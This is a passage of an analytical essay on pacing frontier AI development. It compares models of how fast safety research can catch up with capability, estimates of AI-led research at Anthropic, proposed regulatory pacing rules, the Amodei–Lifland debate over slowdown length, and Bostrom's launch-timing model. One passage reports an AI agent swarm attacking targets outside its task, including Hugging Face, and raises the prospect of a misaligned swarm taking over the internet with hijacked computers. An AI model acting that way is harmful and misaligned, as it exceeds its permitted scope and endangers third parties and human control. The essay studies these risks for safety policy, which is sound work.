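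This condition can make a shortfall grow when it would otherwise have closed. Suppose that in the earlier table AI stops being trustworthy as soon as the margin is negative, so that q falls back to 1 and developers lose the speed-up in safety research just when they need it. The margin at capability 30 is then −9 instead of −6. By capability 50 it is −28, whereas in the original example it had recovered to 4.

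Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train an automated researcher on, and a lab that had an excellent one could still give it too little compute or time. Carlsmith has no clever answer to these shortages, so he still considers capability restraint extremely important.

Others think AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for alignment research until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that people can do even that without first enhancing human intelligence, which would probably require a long pause. Carlsmith answers that any AI able to cause a loss of control could probably also do top-level alignment research, so somebody is likely to have such an AI for at least a while before disaster. This helps with the worry that useful AI will come too late, but it doesn't answer the charge that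 nobody could trust it.

### Barak's case against waiting

Barak disagrees with people who think current alignment is good enough to let an automated researcher take over. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he argues that no single clever idea will solve alignment. Researchers need ways to use large amounts of compute to improve honesty, adherence to users' intentions, and monitoring, including monitoring of systems made up of vast numbers of agents. That will take repeated rounds of experiments, which AI can help to run, but he doesn't expect it to be a "magic bullet".

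If he is right that experiments are the bottleneck, a huge supply of AI researchers would raise q much less than proportionally. If the exponents in Tadepalli's formula also hold for safety research, a hundred times as much labour on the same compute would make progress about 13 times as fast. The speedup may be even smaller if researchers have to wait for each experiment to finish before designing the next.

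He also argues that the requirement rises while developers and customers wait for AI to solve alignment, because they won't keep it in low-stakes uses until then. They are already giving it more consequential work, including capability research.

Carlsmith doesn't recommend waiting either, and lists complacency among the dangers of his approach. He and Barak both want more empirical research. They still disagree about how much safety work AI could do in a short time. Carlsmith thinks a large amount of AI labour might make up for a small amount of time, but Barak's emphasis on repeated experiments suggests that it might not.

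### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company released it with a set of measurements meant to show how fast AI is developing (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes.

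The share of research work that Claude leads is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their usual pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it does lead.

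Code output is an even poorer guide. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company acknowledged that this overstates the productivity gain, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. One reason is that human reviewers have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

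Even a reliable productivity figure has to be converted into an estimate of overall progress. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did at the time. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that work about five times as fast would be enough.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides an outside estimate of p. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the pace of improvement roughly doubled and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

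Tadepalli thinks AI's share of the acceleration is below half, which would put the factor under 1.5. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy them more compute, and he attributes the resulting progress to the compute. A regulator might count some of that progress as an indirect effect of AI, but Tadepalli sees it as a reason to limit research compute.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Cotton-Barratt would expect automation to help with such tasks first, so the speed-up on messier work may be smaller. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated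 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

None of these figures gives a separate value for q. The 26 percent covers all of Anthropic's research and development, and METR measured gains in capability. The closest thing to a separate figure is safety's share of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July. The lab in Gan's scenario gives safety 5 percent of all its compute and capability research 50 percent, so safety gets about 9 percent of its research compute. Anthropic therefore gave safety a smaller share of research compute than Gan's lab does, unless the two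 define safety work differently.

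## How long must capability slow down for safety to catch up?

To catch up, a developer that is short of safety knowledge needs at least as many months as its shortfall divided by the amount it learns each month. If it is 4 units short and learns 0.2 units a month, it needs 20 months, even if capability stands still. Gan uses this arithmetic to test whether a regulator can cap the monthly hazard while also ensuring that no capability level arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12 months represent a lab's lead over a rival, who might overtake the lab if it were delayed any longer.

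In Gan's scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, so the deadline is 30 months. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for all labs together, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The regulator has to set both the deadline and the ceiling before it knows how productive safety research will be.

### The shortest possible time

The ceiling is hardest to meet at the end of takeoff, when the model is most dangerous. Write h(1) for the monthly state hazard of the final model without any protection, and c for the ceiling. By the earlier formula for the difficulty curve, the lab can meet the ceiling only if its safety stock S satisfies

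S ≥ ln(h(1)/c).

A lab learns fastest when all of its compute goes into safety research. Let σ be the safety yield at the usual effort and y the learning multiplier when safety gets 100 percent of the compute. Let a be the productivity of safety research compared with the yield that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so that a = 0.5 means half as much knowledge a month. After T months the lab has at most a × σ × y × T. The time it needs is therefore at least

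T ≥ ln(h(1)/c) / (a × σ × y).

In the scenario, the hazard h(1) is 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would be 94 percent likely within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.05, and each halving of the hazard requires 0.69 units of learning, so the lab needs 5.8 halvings to reach the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, it can learn at most 0.0861 × 2.74 = 0.236 units a month. One halving therefore takes at least 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2.

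The 17.2-month minimum fits within 30 months. But if the productivity of safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times the fitted value Gan assumes, the minimum exceeds 30 months and the lab cannot keep both promises under any policy. At half the fitted value, for example, the lab would need more than 34 months. Pausing, slowing down or doing the research in a different order would not help, because the lab would still have to produce the same knowledge.

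The lab may still need a delay, even though the 17.2-month minimum is shorter than the 18 months that full speed takes. Meeting that minimum would require giving all compute to safety research for the whole period, so the lab would never build the final model. At full speed, with 5 percent of compute in safety, it ends the takeoff with only 1.55 of the 4.05 units it needs. The formula can therefore rule out a pair of promises, but it can't establish that the lab could keep both.

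The required time depends much more on productivity than on how strict the ceiling is. A ceiling ten times as strict adds 2.3 units, or 9.8 months of learning at the fastest rate. Meeting even a limit of one in a million a month, close to the American aviation standard, would take only 63 months at the fitted productivity. But if productivity is a quarter of the fitted value, all these times quadruple. Meeting Gan's ceiling would then take almost six years, and meeting the one-in-a-million limit would take 21 years.

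### Learning first and then repeating the path

Gan constructs a policy that comes fairly close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and trains no stronger models. It then follows the full-speed takeoff schedule exactly a year late, finishing in month 30.

The second phase is cheap because the lab's compute quadruples during the year of waiting, so the original schedule takes an eighth of it instead of half. In general, a lab that starts τ months late can follow the original schedule with a research share of

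x × e^(−Gτ),

where x is the share at full speed and G is the growth rate of compute. The lab can give the other 87.5 percent to safety research, which then runs 2.59 times as fast as usual, close to the maximum of 2.74.

Under this policy, the lab can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the first year adds 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months add 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The lab needs 4.74 units rather than 4.05 because it is still advancing when it reaches the final level. Step hazard there is as large as state hazard, so the total hazard has to fall by a factor of about 114.

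If capability growth slows down, the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 2 percent at the fitted productivity and 8 percent at 0.69 times that productivity. At full speed, the probability is 75 percent at the fitted productivity.

Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose the entire value of the lab's services over the first two years, but only 13 percent over five years. The five-year loss is small because early models are weak and early compute is scarce, so the first two years account for only about 7 percent of the value customers would receive over five.

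A regulator with better evidence about productivity could ask less of labs. If it could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the policy of this kind that sacrifices the least service would be to learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. That would reduce five-year services by 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent. A lab that spends a full year learning and then returns safety to its usual 5 percent would exceed the risk ceiling unless research were 1.08 times as productive as the fitted value.

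A lab probably could not go 30 months without customers while its compute kept doubling every six months, because revenue and investors pay for that compute. But the policy could still work with slower growth. If compute stayed constant during the learning year and then resumed doubling every six months, the lab would need half of its compute to repeat the original path and could use the other half for safety. By Gan's formulas, the productivity it needs would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78.

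### Between the two thresholds

If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has found a policy that keeps both promises or proved that none exists. Most of this gap comes from step hazard. The minimum-time formula includes only state hazard, while a lab that repeats the full-speed path needs an extra halving to cover the danger of its last steps. If all the danger were state hazard, the two thresholds would be 0.66 and 0.68.

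The gap is much wider if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if some of its results stop working on stronger models. With the scenario's even split between state and step hazard, Gan finds these thresholds:

| Safety research | No policy works below | Learning first works from |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yield, all knowledge transfers | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Yield triples over the takeoff | 0.22 | 0.64 |
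| Constant yield, half of the knowledge transfers | 0.49 | 1.07 |

When the yield rises, the minimum-time formula assumes the lab learns at the highest yield from the first day, but a lab that learns first does much of its learning on the weakest model, where the yield is lowest. When knowledge fades, the formula ignores the loss, even though the lab's early knowledge must last the longest. The true threshold could lie anywhere in these wide ranges, and a policy with later learning might do better than Gan's. But if half of the knowledge is lost, learning first fails at the fitted productivity, so its success depends heavily on transfer.

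These thresholds do not depend on the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan sets the ceiling so that a lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling uses exactly a year of delay. If the probability at full speed were 25 percent, every hazard would be about a fifth as large and the matching ceiling would fall to 0.0102 a month, so the final hazard would still have to fall 57-fold. Gan repeats the calculation at 25, 10 and 5 percent and gets thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 each time.

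The result would change if the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492 regardless of the danger. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the final hazard would have to fall only 12-fold, which would take at least 10.5 months. A lower estimate of the danger therefore makes a fixed ceiling easier to meet, but does not make it easier to cut the danger by a given proportion.

The length of takeoff matters a little more. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learning first makes customers lose 43 percent of five-year services because they wait 48 months.

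### Which pacing rules reduce risk?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four options that the United States could start with on its own:

- a temporary pause, with all compute serving customers;
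- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research;
- a lag, under which companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier;
- the monthly cap on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors.

The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would pay for the compute and share the results with its competitors.

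Gan compares versions of these rules, along with a pause in which the lab's research compute goes to safety and a rule that gives safety more of the customers' compute without slowing capability. He adjusts each rule that slows development so that the delay is 12 months. He tests the rules in ten versions of the safety technology. Besides the main scenario, these include higher and lower yields, a yield that triples, half transfer, safety research that speeds up as total compute grows, safety work that also advances capability, and danger that continues after takeoff. The risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent in every version. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off that risk, and a negative number means that the rule increases it.

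| Rule | Main scenario | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, research compute goes to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| More safety compute, no slowdown | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Pause, all compute serves customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| Cap on the monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |

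How much a pause lowers the risk depends heavily on how the lab uses the freed compute. A one-year pause lowers it by 55 points if the research compute moves to safety, but by only 12 if all of it goes to serving customers. Giving safety more compute without any slowdown lowers the risk by more than 12 points.

The cap does surprisingly badly for a rule that targets risk directly. In Gan's simulation, the lab runs at full speed until it reaches the cap in month 13, then slows just enough to stay below it. By then the model is dangerous, and the lab must hold it at that level for a long time while safety research catches up. If research is weak, the wait is longer and the hazard accumulates. With the same cap, the lab arrives 25 months late if research productivity is half the fitted value, and 52 months late if it is a quarter. Minimum shares and pauses cause the same delay however productive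 safety research is, so under those rules poor productivity raises the risk instead.

The risk is high partly because of how the simulated lab complies with the cap. If the lab learns first, it meets the same cap with the same 12-month delay, and at the fitted productivity the risk is 2 percent instead of 64.5 percent. A cap on the monthly hazard alone guarantees very little, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The regulator would also need to limit the cumulative hazard, or have some reason to expect the lab to prepare early.

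The AI Futures Project originally considered a well-run cap the ideal regime. It argued that fixed shares of compute slow development mostly at low capability levels, whereas time is more valuable later, when smarter AI can help with alignment. Gan's results partly support this. The cap narrowly beats minimum shares in two of the ten versions, when the yield triples and when safety research speeds up with total compute. Minimum shares do better in the other eight, sometimes by a wide margin. The project has since become less supportive of a cap, for practical reasons as well. In August it warned that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and by December it argued that this kind of pacing is not right for now.

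### A year or two, or many years?

Dario Amodei argued for a fairly short slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

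Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers had little to learn from models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels and spent it on alignment.

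His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed in November. It proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, employee-like access for evaluators, limits on AI building its own successors, and pacing of the frontier. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

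The AI Futures Project replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI speeds up their work. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement.

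The two sides agree that a shorter delay would help. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. In its worked example, regulation within that margin cuts the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. The two sides disagree about how quickly further research would remove the remaining risk.

The table below uses Gan's formulas to show how much this matters. It gives the probability of catastrophe that remains if the lab pauses at the start of takeoff, moves its research compute into safety, and then follows the same full-speed path it would have taken without a pause. The hazards are scaled so that the risk without a pause is always 75 percent.

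| Productivity of safety research | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 15% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Half | 38% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| A quarter | 56% | 39% | 12% | 5% |
| A tenth | 68% | 61% | 42% | 23% |

At the fitted productivity, Amodei is roughly right. A two-year delay reduces the risk to 3 percent, and a longer delay achieves little because most of the remaining risk comes from keeping the existing model in use. At a quarter of that productivity, Lifland is right, because the risk is still 39 percent after a two-year delay and 5 percent after a ten-year delay.

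Uncertainty between these cases favours the longer slowdown. If someone thinks the fitted value and a quarter of it are equally likely, the average risk is 21 percent after a two-year slowdown and 7 percent after a five-year one. Nearly all of that risk comes from the case where research is weak. Someone could therefore consider Amodei's view as likely as not and still want five years. Lifland's demand for high confidence also favours a longer slowdown, because it requires a plan that works even if research is unproductive.

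The fitted yield also assumes that each halving of the hazard takes as long as the one before. At 2.9 months each, six halvings take about 17 months. If the first took 2.9 months and each later one took 50% longer than the one before, all six would take about 60 months. Researchers might well solve the easier problems first, which would make later halvings slower. In that case Amodei could be right about the gains from an extra year but wrong that a similar effort would make the risk very small.

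Amodei and Lifland also make different assumptions about how well lessons from current models will transfer to much stronger systems. Amodei points to many valuable lessons about current models, while Lifland asks what people need to know about superintelligence. If many of the lessons don't transfer, researchers will have to replace them later, when each month is more dangerous. Neither essay offers a measurement that would show how well they transfer.

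In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if they are. This may explain why Amodei holds the belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is wrong. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Their success doesn't settle whether Amodei is right, because alignment can be easy at current capability levels and very hard at higher ones.

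### What a longer slowdown would require

If the United States can slow down for only about a year on its own, the slowdowns in the later columns of the table would require China's cooperation. The AI Futures Project estimates that international agreements could add years and potentially decades. In its scenario *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

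Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Under this plan, American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but as the third step of his plan, and he acknowledges that it may be hard to achieve.

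A decade-long slowdown also has to limit algorithmic progress as well as computing power. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario objected that researchers could meanwhile discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The objection is more serious for a ten-year slowdown than for a one-year slowdown, because researchers have ten times as long to make such a discovery.

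Current proposals would delay progress by much less than either timescale. In November, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one. By Lifland's median estimate, this would delay the end of takeoff by 3.5 to 5 months, even if it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day period, which would delay the end of takeoff by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. A separate six-week delay to one training run would delay the end of takeoff by two or three days.

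If each month of delay gave researchers an extra month of work at the usual effort and the fitted yield, five months of delay would lower Gan's 75 percent to about 60 percent, and four weeks to about 72 percent.

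## When in development is a pause worth most?

A company or government that can delay AI by only a year or so has to choose when to pause. Waiting is fairly safe early on, but researchers then have only weaker models to study. A later pause lets them study the models that matter most, though those models may cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

### Binder's rule

The simplest model of this choice has a single decision: when to deploy a superintelligent system. Damon Binder published it in 2021, and Gan uses the same trade-off in his own analysis of pauses. Deployment either causes human extinction or goes well and protects humanity from every other threat. Until then, humanity faces a constant risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, at a rate of b a year. If P(t) is the probability that a system deployed at date t causes extinction, the chance of a good outcome is

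e^(−bt) × (1 − P(t)).

Waiting improves this chance as long as

−P′(t) > b × (1 − P(t)).

The left side is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of deployment. The right side is the risk of waiting, which matters only if deployment would have gone well.

If safety work reduces the remaining deployment risk P at a constant proportional rate r, and the background risk is b a year, waiting lowers total risk until P falls to b/(b + r). With b at 0.1 percent a year and r at 10 percent, people should wait until the deployment risk is about 1 percent, which takes about 30 years if it starts at 20 percent. If the background risk were 1 percent a year instead, they should deploy at 9 percent, after about eight years.

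Someone who thought only about their own survival would use a much larger b, because most people are far more likely to die of illness or old age than in a global catastrophe.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to benefit people already alive. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure disease and reverse ageing, so the longer the launch is delayed, the more people die.

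He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which means a mortality rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If the launch succeeds, everyone's mortality falls to about that of a healthy 20-year-old, a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching immediately therefore gives people more expected years than never launching as long as the risk of failure is below 97 percent. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

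People can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom writes the risk at date t as p₀ × e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today. If safety improves by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). The expected number of remaining years is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second counts the years after it, for those who survive until then, if the launch succeeds. The best launch date is

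t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Substituting this date into the risk formula shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's threshold, with ordinary mortality in place of the risk of extinction. If the risk is already below the threshold, they should launch immediately.

The table gives the best waiting times from Bostrom's formula.

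| Yearly safety progress | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 5% today | 20% today | 50% today | 80% today | 95% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
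| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table prints 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.)

The longest waits come at middling rates of progress. To see why, compare the gain and loss from waiting a little longer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is the risk that safety work removes in a year. The right side is the share of people who would die that year and miss a successful launch, minus a small allowance for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait.

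At a starting risk of 50 percent, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 1.2 percentage points of risk. If safety progress cuts the remaining risk by 1 percent a year, the wait removes only half a point, so launching immediately is better. If it cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the first year removes about 5 points, and waiting stays worthwhile for more than nine years. At 90 percent a year, waiting is extremely valuable at first, but after 20 months the risk is down to about 1 percent and further waiting gains little. The longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year.

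Bostrom also refines the basic model, which gives a wait of eight months when the starting risk is 20 percent and progress is 10 percent a year. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year raises the wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, people should launch immediately. Adding diminishing returns to extra years of life brings the wait back to 1.1 years. The assumption about lifespan matters more than any of these changes. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the basic formula would give a wait of almost 11 years.

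### Advance quickly, then pause

In the basic model, safety improves at the same rate whether or not anyone has built the dangerous system. Bostrom's multiphase model drops this assumption. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems and do not know which algorithms the final one will use, so progress is moderate. In Phase 2, they have the actual system and can test it under controlled conditions, increase its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress at first, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

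His main scenarios divide Phase 2 into four stages. The last column shows how far a 50 percent risk would fall by the end of each stage.

| Stage after AGI exists | Length | Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | Unlimited | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

In Bostrom's model, if AGI already exists and its risk is 5 percent, the best pause lasts 3.6 months. For a risk of 20 or 50 percent it lasts 1.3 years, and for 80 percent it lasts 6.3 years. These pauses end exactly when the first three stages end, so their length depends heavily on when Bostrom assumes that research slows down, and he has no measurements of that.

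Bostrom's advice for the two phases is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly through Phase 1 and take more time in Phase 2. Suppose AGI would normally take another ten years to build, while safety improves by 5 percent a year. If people could build it at any earlier date, and the risk today is 20 or 50 percent, their best plan would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule. This is because as many lives are lost in a year of Phase 1 as in a year of Phase 2, but safety improves much less.

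In this model, haste reduces safety only by leaving people fewer years to do safety research. The case for hurrying through Phase 1 would be weaker if haste also made the system itself more dangerous, as it does in models where taking a step faster makes it riskier.

The multiphase model also treats the finished system as harmless until someone launches it. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by letting everyone's mortality change when AGI appears, for example because other AI systems make war or biological attacks more likely. If mortality doubles, the best pause for a risk of 20 percent falls from 1.3 years to about seven months.

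Safety tests can make the length of the pause depend on what researchers find. In Bostrom's model, researchers start unsure whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because people launch sooner when tests go well, but the average risk rises by 1.5 percentage points. Testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

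Bostrom also gives a political reason to save the pause for later. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

### Counting only existing people

Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, and says it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom still thinks that superintelligence could cause extinction. He reaches a different conclusion because he counts only the interests of existing people. For them, a failed launch is about as bad as dying in any other way, and the loss of all future generations doesn't make it worse.

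In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting only existing people's own years of life leaves out much of what they want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

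Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that it helps to study the parts separately. He had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside for future work that may never happen. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

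Habryka's answer matters because even a little concern for future people makes the wait much longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Binder's rule, which aims only at humanity's survival, gave a wait of about 30 years for the same starting risk and a similar rate of progress.

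The reader who reran the model also compared two deals. In the first, superintelligence has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. In the second, it certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest very long lives. The two have equal value in the basic model. Most people would find the second monstrous, though the first is worse for anyone who wants humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that the 97 percent limit is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, not a risk he calls acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. This is a fair defence of the 97 percent figure, but the same comparison applies to the lower risks allowed in his timing models.

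Another objection is that something other than superintelligence might save the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough would make longer waits worthwhile. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Without that estimate, the short waits in his main tables depend on people continuing to die at today's rate.

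The model does not postpone the launch forever. If it gives a three-year wait today, it will give a two-year wait next year, because the risk will be lower by then.

### The value of a month

Gan leaves ordinary deaths out of his calculation, so his results do not depend on this dispute. He weighs the safety knowledge a lab gains during a pause against the state hazard of its existing model.

Suppose a lab pauses at date t for a short time ε and then follows the path it would have followed without the pause, so that idle compute does not speed up its later progress. Let m be the amount of safety knowledge the lab gains per month of pause. The pause multiplies every later hazard by e^(−mε), which is about 1 − mε. If A(t) is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the pause reduces it by about m × A(t) × ε.

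After allowing for the knowledge the lab already has, the state hazard during the pause is w(t) = h(F) × e^(−S) a month, so the pause adds about w(t) × ε. The net saving per month of pause is therefore

v(t) = m × A(t) − w(t).

At the start of Gan's scenario, with the usual safety effort, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A month of pause is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Gan's formulas give the following values later in the takeoff. The last column shows the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff if the lab pauses for 12 months from that date, compared with 75 percent without a pause.

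| Month | Hazard saved by learning | Hazard of standing still | Value of a month | Risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

The value of a month of pause falls slowly for the first year, then sharply, and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the existing model is itself dangerous, and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. If the lab moves its research compute into safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast and a pause stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If all compute serves customers, the lab learns half as fast and a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

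This is Binder's comparison again, except that safety research in Gan's model reduces both the danger ahead and the danger of waiting, by the same proportion. In Bostrom's model, it does not reduce the ordinary deaths that make waiting harmful. So if the first month of a pause is worth taking in Gan's model, every later month is too, and the lab ends the pause only because it has used up its lead over rivals.

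### Early and late pauses compared

The value of a month falls from the first day partly because Gan's main scenario holds the safety yield constant and lets all knowledge transfer to stronger models. Gan therefore varies these assumptions. In each test, the lab pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute into safety and then follows its original path a year late. He rescales the hazards so that the risk without a pause is always 75 percent.

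| Safety yield | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

An immediate pause is best when knowledge transfers fully, even if the yield triples. Poor transfer alone delays the best start by two months, and waiting until then gains only 0.03 percentage points. The best start moves to month 9.2 only when the yield triples and half of the knowledge stops working.

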